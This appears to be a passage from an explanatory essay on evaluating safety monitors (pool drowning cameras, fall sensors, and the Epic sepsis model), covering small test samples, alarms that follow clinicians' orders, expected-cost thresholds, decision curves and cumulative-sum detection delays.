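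The averages also hide large differences. In the test with swimmers and the standard dummy, one system detected every drop within 30 seconds and another detected 46%. There were only 24 drops in each pool, so by the rule of three even the system with the perfect score could have a miss rate as high as about 12%. Each system was also in its own pool, so the worst result could have come from the software or from the building. The systems did worse in corners and where the floor sloped.

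ukactive concluded that skin and clothing colour made no significant difference. That seems too confident. In the empty pool the four colour combinations did about equally well, at 81% to 90% within 30 seconds. With swimmers present, the systems detected 92% of drops when both skin and clothing were dark, and 46% when both were light. All four pools had white or mostly white floors, so a pale dummy would have been harder to see. There were only 24 drops for each combination, and the "dark-skinned" dummy was a light one in dark clothing because the researchers couldn't find one to buy. Still, a gap of that size calls for a larger test.

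These results are seven years old and are weak evidence of how well any current product works. They are still a useful warning about test conditions, because the lifelike dummy was no harder to detect than the standard one in an empty pool but much harder among swimmers. A test that only switched to the lifelike dummy, or only added swimmers, would not have revealed the problem.

Most academic research on newer methods has not tested for this. *Advances in Machine Learning Paradigms for Reliable Swimming Pool Drowning Detection* (Chepkorir, Orowe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 years of work and included 30 studies. Their mean accuracy was above 92.9%, but few of them reported detection rates, false alarms or delays. When emergencies are rare, accuracy is a very weak measure of how well a monitor works, as the previous section explained.

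Only five of the 30 studies reported any validation in real conditions. None tested its model on another team's data, and all used private datasets, so outsiders could not check the results. Fewer than a tenth dealt with glare, crowding or swimmers who block the camera's view. Chepkorir and colleagues rated all 30 as having a high risk of bias. A buyer can't use a figure from this literature to estimate how a model will perform in a crowded pool, though some of the models may be very good, and commercial systems may have been tested better than the academic ones.

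### Staged falls and real ones

Falls at home are common enough for researchers to study real ones, which is useful because staged falls differ from them. A volunteer who falls for a study is usually young, knows the fall is coming, and lands on something soft. An older person may clutch at a table on the way down, and the sensor then records a weaker jolt than it would in the laboratory.

*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015) reports a field test of a prototype that measured acceleration. Sixteen older people, some with a history of falls and some without, provided 15,500 hours of data. They had 15 falls, and the sensor detected 12 (80%). The researchers note that earlier devices had done well in laboratories, but hardly anyone knew how they performed in daily life.

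With only 15 falls, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. The false alarm rate of 0.049 an hour is far more certain because it is based on about 760 false alarms, more than 60 for every fall the sensor detected. A small change to the analysis halved the rate to one every 40 hours of use. This may slightly overstate the improvement, since an adjustment that suits existing recordings may work less well on new ones.

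Measuring an 80% detection rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 real falls. At the rate in this study, recording that many falls would take roughly 250,000 hours of use. That is a large project for a research team, but 10,000 people wearing a watch day and night produce that many hours in just over a day.

A watch company with that many older customers therefore has plenty of real falls in its data, but it doesn't know where most of the missed ones are. It could phone a random sample of customers every week and ask whether they had fallen, though some would forget and others might not want to admit it. Even so, the company would learn more about missed falls from the survey than from another thousand drops onto a mattress.

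### Scores that follow the doctor

Hospitals have thousands of real sepsis cases to test a model on, so small numbers are less of a problem. But a model that appears to predict sepsis may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model reads both orders in the electronic record, and at 2:20 the patient's score passes the threshold. At 3:00, new laboratory results show that the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the criteria will credit the model with a 40-minute warning, although the doctor was treating the patient before the alarm.

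Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of stays with sepsis at Michigan, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was especially prone to this problem because it used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

The model's AUROC (0.5 is no better than a coin toss) fell along with its detection rate as the researchers removed later scores. It was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before patients met the criteria, and 0.47 when they also removed scores from after the first sign of treatment. When they removed only the scores from after the first blood culture order, it was 0.53. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so this drop is roughly what one would expect if the model had been picking up their suspicion.

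Part of the drop occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay, and any model will do worse with less. At the first sign of treatment, septic patients had a median of 22 orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 over the same interval, so perhaps more than half of its loss came from having less information.

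An alarm that can't rank patients before their doctors act is no use to a nurse as an early warning, whatever the cause. But the cause matters to the alarm's maker, which can remove antibiotics from the inputs but can't create laboratory results that don't exist yet.

Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Those studies don't address how many emergencies the monitor found by itself. A reminder that arrives after the doctor first suspects an emergency might still speed up treatment, but it should not count towards that number.

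*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of the same version, also found little warning. It covers 145,885 visits to two American emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alarm in 2,253 visits with sepsis and raised none in another 3,180. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half the alarms gave no advance warning. The detection rate was 14.7% when counting only alarms within a six-hour window around sepsis.

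The second version seems to have largely fixed the problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 across the four health systems, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted scores from before sepsis onset. Blood lactate often rises in severe sepsis, and a lactate order is often the first sign that a doctor is worried. In the cases the model detected, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

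Those hospitals were using the model's alarms at the time, so an alarm could have prompted the orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians. Under the usual research definition of sepsis, the model did no worse when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

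Wong and colleagues saw almost no fall at that point, and it isn't clear why the two studies differ. In the hidden test, precision averaged over all thresholds rose while the AUROC fell, which suggests the restriction removed late scores but also changed the mix of patients. Even 0.75 is far better than the first version's 0.47. On this evidence, the new model detects some sepsis before doctors act, although its lead may be smaller than the headline figures imply.

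Those headline figures also use each patient's highest score. In Tuttle and colleagues' Boston data, the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 by that measure and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately.

The official time of onset may be too late a point from which to measure how early an alarm came. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read summaries of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a point seven hours before the patient met the research definition of sepsis. A model that gives four hours' warning of that onset would be three hours behind them. Clinicians on a busy ward may well be slower than clinicians reading a tidy summary, so seven hours is probably too demanding as a target. But an alarm can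 count as early in a study and still come too late to inform clinicians who would already have treated the patient.

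## Where to set the threshold: weighing a miss against a false alarm

An operator may know how many emergencies a monitor catches and how many false alarms it gives at each threshold, but still has to choose a threshold. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with invented figures for breast screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose probability of cancer is at least 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. Whether finding 15 more of every 100 cancers justifies frightening 30 more of every 100 healthy women depends on how bad each kind of error is.

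### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that, given everything a monitor has measured, the probability of an emergency is p. An alarm does good worth B if the emergency is real, and harm worth C if it isn't. Compared with silence, the alarm gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worth sounding when the gain is larger than the loss:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

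If a true alarm does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the monitor should sound whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 100. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out thresholds of this kind for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither.

B is only the harm that the response would prevent. This is usually much less than the whole harm of the emergency, so B is easy to overestimate. Suppose a pool operator thinks a death is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, but only one true alarm in ten saves a life, because lifeguards see most drownings for themselves and reach some of the others too late. B is then 10,000 times C, and the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. An operator who used the whole harm of a death would set it at about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low.

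In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) make the same subtraction for ovarian cancer. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which they estimate at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold for surgery is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

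The more effective the response to an alarm, the lower the threshold should be. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk of at least 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose doctors already treat most septic patients before the alarm gains little from each true alarm, and should set a higher threshold than one whose doctors are slower to treat sepsis. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for end-of-life care, likewise counts only the benefits a model adds to those of routine care.

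The rule works only if p is a real probability. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and might refuse a biopsy he needed. Before using the rule, a hospital has to check that about ten in every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop sepsis.

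### The same rule for raw evidence

Many monitors don't produce a probability. They produce a reading, such as how long a body has been still or how hard a wrist hit the floor. For these it is easier to work with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the reading is in an emergency than at other times. Multiplying the odds before the reading by this ratio gives the odds after it, and the alarm is worth sounding when those odds reach C ÷ B. If π is the base rate, the monitor should therefore sound when

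likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [C ÷ B]

Swets and colleagues credit this rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of a theory of detecting electronic signals. The rule requires stronger evidence for an alarm when the emergency is rarer, and weaker evidence when responding to it is more valuable.

In an invented example, one in every 10,000 of a monitor's checks is an emergency, and a true alarm does 1,000 times as much good as a false one does harm. An alarm is then worth raising only if the reading is at least 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about ten, times as likely in an emergency as in an ordinary check. Suppose the readings, measured in standard deviations, form two bell curves of equal width, centred on 0 for ordinary checks and 3 for emergencies. The likelihood ratio at a reading of x is e^(3x − 4.5), which reaches ten when x is about 2.27. With the threshold there,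 the monitor catches about 77% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on about 1.2% of ordinary checks.

The table compares this threshold with four others over a million checks, which include 100 emergencies. The last column adds 1,000 for each emergency caught and subtracts one for each false alarm.

| Emergencies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 250,000 | 1 in 2,500 | −151,000 |
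| 90 | 43,000 | 1 in 480 | 47,000 |
| **77** | **11,700** | **1 in 150** | **65,000** |
| 60 | 3,000 | 1 in 51 | 57,000 |
| 10 | 9 | about 1 in 2 | 10,000 |

At the best threshold, the monitor misses 23 of every 100 emergencies, and only one alarm in 150 is true. Setting the threshold so that half the alarms are true would make the monitor miss 90 of every 100 emergencies. Setting it to catch 99 would produce a false alarm in a quarter of all checks, and the operator would be better off switching the monitor off.

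A high share of false alarms is therefore not enough by itself to show that a threshold is bad, nor is a miss enough to show negligence. In the forum post *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers call a boy an alarmist each time no wolf appears, although he only ever said there was a 5% chance of one. A fair critic of a threshold has to dispute the base rate, the values of B and C, or the quality of the monitor.

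Precision can also mislead an operator who is thinking of raising the threshold, because it is an average over all alarms. In the example, one alarm in 150 is true overall, but only about one in 1,000 of those that just pass the threshold is true. Raising the threshold slightly would remove only these weakest alarms, so the operator should base the decision on their value.

Nobody knows B ÷ C exactly, but a rough figure is often good enough. If the true ratio in the example is 1,000 and the operator uses 500 or 2,000, the monitor loses less than 5% of its net good. But it loses about a quarter if the operator uses 100, and more than half if the operator uses 10,000.

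### Net benefit and decision curves

Different hospitals will put different values on a true alarm, so a researcher testing a model can't choose one ratio for all of them. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating a model's value across a range of thresholds instead. For each threshold probability t, the calculation is

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ N) − (false alarms ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

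where N is the number of people. By the expected-cost rule, t ÷ (1 − t) equals C ÷ B, so it works as an exchange rate between false alarms and true ones. A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against t. It also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one, because a model that can't beat both has no use.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, consider 100 men who are candidates for a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have a dangerous cancer. Doctors using a new blood marker would biopsy 72 of the men and find 22 of the cancers. If a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, each needless biopsy cancels out a ninth of a cancer found. Biopsying everyone then scores 25 − 75 ÷ 9 = 16.7, and using the marker scores 22 − 50 ÷ 9 = 16.4. The marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy, but with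 this weighting that doesn't make up for the three cancers it misses.

The same calculation works with the 2021 Michigan figures for the Epic Sepsis Model. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 hospital stays, where one unit is the benefit of finding one sepsis case with no false alarms.

| One case found is worth | Epic alarms | Evaluate everyone | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −10 | −120 | 0 |
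| 10 false alarms | 6 | −27 | 0 |
| 30 false alarms | 17 | 35 | 0 |

At the threshold Michigan used, responding to the alarms was the best of these three policies only if finding one case was worth between about 7 and 17 false alarms. Below 7, the hospital would have done better without the alarms. Above 17, its staff should also have evaluated the patients who set off no alarm, because one in 18 of them had sepsis. A full decision curve would adjust the alarm threshold to match the number of false alarms that finding a case is worth, which might widen the range. The calculation also favors the model, because it gives full credit for alarms about patients whom doctors were already treating.

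The exchange rate in net benefit is subjective, as critics say, but Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers can vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. They suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. In their example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their cancer risk were above 20%. A sepsis team could ask its nurses how many patients they would examine to find one case they would otherwise have missed.

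The threshold has to be based on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. A decision curve only shows whether the model is worth using at that threshold. Some researchers mistakenly use the curve to choose the threshold, by finding the range where the model does best and recommending a threshold within it.

A decision curve can also leave out harm caused by false alarms. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. Its decision curve looked favourable, but nearly 70% of the patients it marked as high risk survived to leave hospital. The study warns that such predictions could make doctors give up on patients too early. It adds that the curve did not account for this harm, which means that C in the rule was too low.

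### Catching every case

Some people would reject this kind of weighing and set the monitor to catch every emergency, however many false alarms it raised. At a pool, this is a reasonable first instinct. The hypothetical pool described earlier has 9,000 false alarms in five years. If each takes 20 seconds of a lifeguard's time, the total is 50 hours, which seems little time to spend for a good chance of saving a child.

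A rule against accepting any misses would also have a practical benefit, because it would stop operators from raising the threshold too far in response to complaints. They will tend to do this because staff notice and complain about every false alarm, while most misses go unrecorded.

But if emergencies and ordinary events can produce the same readings, no useful threshold catches every emergency. To catch 99.9% of emergencies in the worked example, the monitor would give a false alarm in more than half of all checks. Besides causing a few seconds of annoyance, false alarms can put other people at risk. A lifeguard who is dealing with an alarm may not be watching the other swimmers. Wynants and colleagues note that where patients wait a long time for specialist care, false positives delay treatment for people who need it. Setting a threshold without considering false alarms therefore ignores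 the deaths they can cause.

Making the first response easier is a better way to catch more emergencies. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds, each for a different action. A pool monitor could show a lifeguard an image at a low probability and sound a siren only at a higher one, because glancing at a screen takes less effort than running to the poolside. Similarly, *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU (2026)* suggests that staff could use a continuous risk score for general awareness and receive alarms only for the patients at highest risk.

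### A fixed number of alarms

A hospital could instead work out how many alarms its staff can answer and alert them to only that many patients, choosing those with the highest scores. This avoids having to put a value on a life, and it takes into account that an alarm doesn't help if nobody can answer it. A manager can also check whether the ward is keeping to the limit, which is much easier than checking an estimate of B. Mou and colleagues recommend tying the alarm threshold to the beds and staff available.

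Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, show how much staffing can matter. They used records from eight New York hospitals to simulate a physician assistant who covers 200 patients per shift and has time to check between 10 and 100 of them. The assistant has a 60% chance of checking a patient after an alarm and a 10% chance without one. When the threshold always flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients, up to 40% fewer sepsis cases received timely treatment than with the best threshold. When time was short, the best threshold for the second version of Epic's sepsis model flagged only about 8% of patients. The 60% and 10% figures came from discussions with a clinician at the hospitals, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

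When staff are limited, the best number of alarms can be higher than the number that just fills their time. In a simpler example, Chan and colleagues imagine 100 people, 20 places, and the same probabilities of asking for a place, 60% with an alarm and 10% without. Flagging the top 20 people produces 20 requests on average, which exactly fills the places. Flagging 30 produces 25 requests, and if staff choose among them at random, fewer places go to people whom the algorithm didn't flag. The expected number of real cases served rises only from 14.0 to 14.2, however. If staff see only the people who set off an alarm, it's best to raise just enough alarms to fill their time.

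Alerting on a fixed number of patients also ignores how ill each one is, because it uses only their ranking, and better arithmetic won't fix that. On a quiet night the ten highest-scoring patients may all be well, and the nurse visits them unnecessarily. On a bad night the eleventh may have a 30% risk of sepsis and set off no alarm. In a pool the ranking can't be done in time, because a lifeguard can't wait until closing time to learn which five events were the day's most serious. An operator can still choose a threshold that gives about five false alarms a day, the limit in the pool standard, but the number will vary from day to day.

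The expected-cost rule can take staffing into account without fixing the number of alarms. On a busy shift, a false alarm takes the nurse away from someone who probably needs her, so C is higher and the threshold should be higher than on a quiet shift. The hospital can also ask whether it has enough nurses, whereas fixing the number of alarms means taking current staffing as given. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers calculate the "realized net benefit" that a model can achieve with limited resources, such as three free intensive care beds. The difference between that and the benefit with unlimited resources is a rough measure of the value of adding beds.

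### Minimising expected cost

The best argument for the expected-cost rule is that every threshold implies a ratio of B to C, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. For the ovarian cancer model, a threshold of 31% produces the fewest errors, but it implies that finding a cancer is worth only about two needless operations. The 31% threshold finds 88% of cancers, while the 6% threshold finds 98%.

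*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* used the threshold that maximises F1, a statistic that combines precision and detection rate. The model caught 26.6% of deteriorations, and 25.1% of its alarms were true. An extra alarm raises F1 only if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1, so the cutoff here is about 13%. This implies that catching one deterioration is worth about seven false alarms. A hospital might agree with that, but maximising F1 doesn't take the consequences for patients into account.

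The rule doesn't require putting a price on a life, because it uses only the ratio of B to C, and both can be measured in harm to people. Wynants and colleagues put death and severe illness on both sides of their calculation. For a sepsis alarm, C would include side effects of unnecessary antibiotics and the delay to other patients. Many people object that a life has no price, and that objection applies more strongly to an operator that compares the risk to swimmers with its own wage bill. Staff wages can't be left out entirely, since the money could pay for safety elsewhere, but an operator that counts them should say so.

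The objection that the benefits and harms fall on different people is harder to answer. Suppose a true fall alarm does an older man living alone 200 units of good, and a false one does him 1 unit of harm through embarrassment. His best threshold is 1 ÷ 201, or 0.5%. If a false alarm also does 9 units of harm to the ambulance service and its other patients, the best threshold for everyone together is 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, almost ten times as high. Adding up the harms gives a threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold is fair to the man, the ambulance crew and the other patients. A care home that lowers its threshold to protect residents should also consider giving the night staff more help, since they have to answer the extra alarms.

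False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to later ones, which the simple rule ignores. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied this problem for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If people always respond in the same way, the best threshold is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they prevent, which is the simple rule in different notation. If people respond less as false alarms increase, that threshold is no longer the best. Paté-Cornell (1986) included people's memory of previous alerts in an earlier model of warning systems, described in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*.

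In the worked example, a higher threshold could get help to slightly more people, even though the monitor would catch fewer emergencies. Suppose that for each percentage point of checks with a false alarm, responders ignore another 20% of all alarms. At the original threshold, the monitor catches 77 emergencies out of 100, but responders act on only 77% of alarms and so reach 59 people. At the higher threshold, the monitor catches 67 and gives less than half as many false alarms. Responders then act on 89% of alarms and reach 60 people.

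The 20% is invented, and the real effect will depend on the people and the setting. An operator may be able to reduce it by explaining false alarms. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next alarm. The objection is a reason to increase C, but the rule still holds.

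### Different thresholds for different people

If B and C are the same for everyone, so is the threshold probability, but it takes less evidence to reach it for someone at higher risk. Suppose a monitor makes a million checks on each of two groups, with the same bell curves and the same ratio of B to C as before. One check in 1,000 involves an emergency in the high-risk group (swimmers with epilepsy, say), and one in 10,000 does in the low-risk group. The operator can follow the rule and require less evidence for the high-risk group, or it can require the same evidence for everyone, set at a level that gives the same total number of false alarms.

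| | High-risk emergencies caught, out of 1,000 | Low-risk emergencies caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence threshold set for each group | 933 | 77 |
| Same evidence threshold for everyone | 893 | 89 |

Separate thresholds catch 28 more emergencies in total, but they make the monitor more likely to miss a low-risk swimmer who is drowning, and she is in just as much danger as any other drowning swimmer. An operator could reasonably decide that equal protection is worth losing 28 detections out of 1,100. That choice would be harder to defend if the two groups differed more in risk.

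Using one threshold for everyone can still treat groups unequally. In Tuttle and colleagues' Boston data, older patients without sepsis were far more likely than younger ones to set off a false alarm. Sometimes separate thresholds are clearly right. A normal heart rate for a baby would be alarming in a teenager, so a children's ward that used one limit for both would get useless alarms or miss real emergencies.

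B can also differ between people. If someone falls while living alone, an alarm may be the only way anyone will find out, so it does more good than for someone whose husband is in the next room. A lower threshold for the person living alone seems fair, because it makes up for the help she lacks. But health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, which count both how long people live and how well. If an operator measured B that way, an 85-year-old would need stronger evidence of an emergency than a 25-year-old, because she has fewer years left to live. Many people would regard that as discrimination, and an operator can avoid it by giving every life saved the same value.

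Patients also differ in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues contrast a father of school-age children, who wants to find any cancer early, with a patient who dislikes medical procedures and would accept a biopsy only at a higher risk. Someone who buys a fall monitor could likewise choose her own threshold, at least for alarms that go to her family. She has a weaker claim to set the threshold for ambulance calls, because other people need ambulances too. Swimmers in a public pool can't each choose a threshold, because the same cameras and lifeguards serve them all.

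Finally, separate thresholds depend on knowing each group's base rate, and the records may be wrong. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in some group, that group's recorded base rate will be too low, because researchers often identify cases from what doctors ordered. A hospital that set thresholds by group would then require stronger evidence before sounding an alarm for the patients its doctors already overlook. In Chan and colleagues' model, by contrast, the best threshold is lower when the patients whom staff are least likely to check unprompted are also those at highest risk, so that alarms reach more of them.

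## How long a monitor should wait before sounding the alarm

The thresholds in the previous section apply to one reading at a time. Most monitors take a new reading every second or so, and each one can confirm or contradict the last. Someone on a pool floor for one second may be a child picking up a toy, but after 20 seconds, drowning is far more likely. A monitor can therefore become more certain by waiting, and its waiting time acts as a second threshold. Waiting too briefly causes more false alarms, while waiting too long means the alarm comes too late to help and counts as a miss.

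### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and its readings again form two bell curves of equal width. This time the curves are only one standard deviation apart, centred on 0 at ordinary times and on 1 in an emergency, so they overlap heavily and a single reading is weak evidence. If the monitor sounded the alarm whenever one reading passed a limit, and the operator accepted one false alarm per 12-hour day, the limit would have to be about 4.1. An emergency would then last about a quarter of an hour, on average, before a reading passed the limit.

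A monitor can detect the same emergency in about 20 seconds by adding up the evidence. The statistician E. S. Page devised this method, the cumulative-sum test, in the 1950s for quality control in factories. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes how it works. Each second, the monitor adds the natural logarithm of the new reading's likelihood ratio to a running total. Readings typical of an emergency raise the total, and ordinary ones lower it. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a set limit.

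With these two curves, the amount to add is the reading minus 0.5. In this invented run, the emergency begins at the third second.

| Second | Reading | Evidence added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.2 |

Without the reset, an uneventful hour would leave the total at about −1,800, and an emergency would take another hour to bring it back to zero.

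When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ evidence gained per second

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies Page's test to errors by language models, explains that a monitor has to collect about ln γ units of evidence before it sounds the alarm if false alarms are to be a time γ apart on average. The delay is therefore about ln γ divided by the rate at which evidence arrives. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, reports that he showed in 1971 that Page's test comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. Moustakides later proved that the test is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of worst-case delay.

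In the example, an emergency adds an average of 0.5 units of evidence a second. The last column of the next table shows the delay if the curves were half as far apart, which would cut the evidence to 0.125 units a second.

| One false alarm per | Evidence needed | Delay at 0.5 units a second | Delay at 0.125 units a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 8.2 | 16 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 12-hour day | 10.7 | 21 seconds | 85 seconds |
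| 30 such days | 14.1 | 28 seconds | 113 seconds |

(These are approximations. A more exact calculation for the 0.5 column gives delays about three seconds shorter.)

Going from one false alarm an hour to one a month adds only 12 seconds of delay, because each extra second makes false alarms about 40% rarer. Veeravalli and Banerjee found a similar pattern when they simulated a related test with the same two curves. Reducing the chance of a false alarm from 12% to about 1 in 180,000 raised the average delay from 7 readings to 28. A clearer signal shortens the delay much more than allowing more false alarms does. Halving the distance between the curves quadruples every delay in the table.

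A pool monitor also has to watch many people at once. If it runs a separate test on each of 50 swimmers, each test has to be 50 times as strict to keep the total at one false alarm a day, which adds about eight seconds to the wait before an alarm.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the maker knows how readings behave normally and in an emergency. It also assumes that the change is sudden and lasting, and that each reading adds new evidence. A busy pool can violate all these assumptions.

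Other swimmers may hide the victim from the camera. If they do so half the time and the total pauses whenever the victim is hidden, a delay of 21 seconds becomes about 43. If the software mistakes a passing swimmer for the hidden one, the total may instead drop to zero. If that happens every 15 seconds, the alarm may never sound. Blocked views may partly explain why the systems in ukactive's 2019 tests were so much slower when swimmers were present.

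Each new video frame also adds little evidence, because a body that is still in one frame will almost certainly be still in the next, a twenty-fifth of a second later. Software that treated every frame as independent could reach its alarm limit up to 25 times too fast, both for swimmers holding their breath and for those who are drowning. Researchers have extended the test to readings that depend on one another, but someone still has to work out how the readings from a real pool are related.

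Some false alarms come from swimmers who look exactly as if they are drowning. A teenager holding her breath on the pool floor can set off the alarm just as a drowning swimmer would, and waiting longer helps only if she comes up before the alarm sounds. According to Tipton and Montgomery, people in warm water can hold their breath for about 45 to 60 seconds, so a wait of 10 or even 30 seconds won't reliably separate the two cases.

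### Waiting for a motionless body

Many pool systems use a simpler rule: they sound the alarm once a body has been motionless for a fixed time. Poseidon waits 10 seconds, as Maher reports in *Poseidon system making Olympic swimming safer* (2024). Mobotix (2020) says in a sales flyer that SwimEye, another camera system, detects someone lying on the bottom in 5 to 20 seconds, and that a lifeguard needs about a minute. The existing international standard, ISO 20380, allows a set-off time of up to 15 seconds.

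The set-off time can be a small part of the total detection delay, because the timer starts only when the body stops moving. If a swimmer's heart stops and he sinks at once, a 10-second timer might sound 15 seconds after he goes under. A conscious swimmer may struggle under water for much longer. Tipton and Montgomery cite an old experiment in which submerged dogs struggled for an average of 71 seconds. If a swimmer struggled that long, a 10-second timer would sound 81 seconds after he went under.

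Some victims move for even longer. In *The Visible Behaviour of Drowning Persons*, Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens (2020) studied videos of 52 people, most of them in pools, with help from water-safety experts. One adult went under while swimming and kept making weak, uncoordinated movements for almost four minutes. A timer that restarted at every movement might not have sounded in that time. A cumulative sum could do better, since a weak movement would lower the total only a little.

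In another video, a child who had seemed to be tumbling in play floated motionless just below the surface for around three minutes before another visitor pulled the child out. A pool-floor system could miss this. Eisele (2018) warns in *Neue Regelwerke für Unterwassererkennungssysteme*, a presentation on the German and international rules, that such systems may not detect people floating at or just under the surface.

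### Looking for earlier signs

*Deep Learning and 5G and Beyond for Child Drowning Prevention* criticises pool-floor detection for losing critical time, because it cannot detect victims until they have sunk. The paper's own system uses cameras above the water, but the paper acknowledges that ripples make swimmers hard to pick out from there.

ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), the draft standard for early detection, defines a struggle as at least three submersions within 45 seconds, totalling at least 20 seconds under water, with less than two metres of sideways movement. The system must sound the alarm within about 45 seconds of the first submersion. For someone who goes under without a struggle, the limit is about 30 seconds.

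Suppose a swimmer struggles at the surface for 60 seconds, sinks, and keeps moving under water for another 60. A pool-floor system with a 10-second timer sounds the alarm after 130 seconds, while an early-distress system that barely meets the draft sounds it after 45. But the pool-floor system is faster for the swimmer whose heart stops, taking 15 seconds when the early-distress system takes 30, so a pool could sensibly use both.

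Early signs are harder to interpret than a still body. In the videos, 19 of the 52 victims were children who seemed to be playing alone. In 13 cases, other people, some within arm's reach, seemed to look at the victim and do nothing. Five victims disappeared as soon as they entered the water, so there may also be no struggle to detect.

The most promising sign may be how often a swimmer resurfaces, which software can count. On average, the five victims who appeared to lose consciousness on film struggled for 92 seconds and resurfaced 13 times. But Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens studied only people in trouble, so their study doesn't show how often children at play do the same, and a maker needs both figures to calculate a likelihood ratio. The difficulty of telling play from drowning may be why ISO's draft has a looser limit on false alarms than the older standard.

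### Do 15 more seconds matter?

Germany's guideline for pool cameras allows 30 seconds before the alarm, twice the international limit. According to ukactive, this is partly because the software may need more computing time when there are swimmers in the pool. (Eisele says the test takes place at 75% of the pool's rated capacity, though ukactive found no such minimum.) The other reason ukactive gives is the guideline's claim that a somewhat longer wait does not worsen the victim's prognosis, while a shorter one risks more false alarms.

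Drowning research is consistent with the argument about prognosis but can't confirm it, because the studies measure time under water too coarsely. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a meta-analysis of 24 cohort studies in which the finest comparison was between people submerged for up to five or six minutes and people submerged for longer. Outcomes were better with shorter submersion at every cut-off, though the evidence was mostly of low quality. A study like that could not detect a real effect of 15 seconds.

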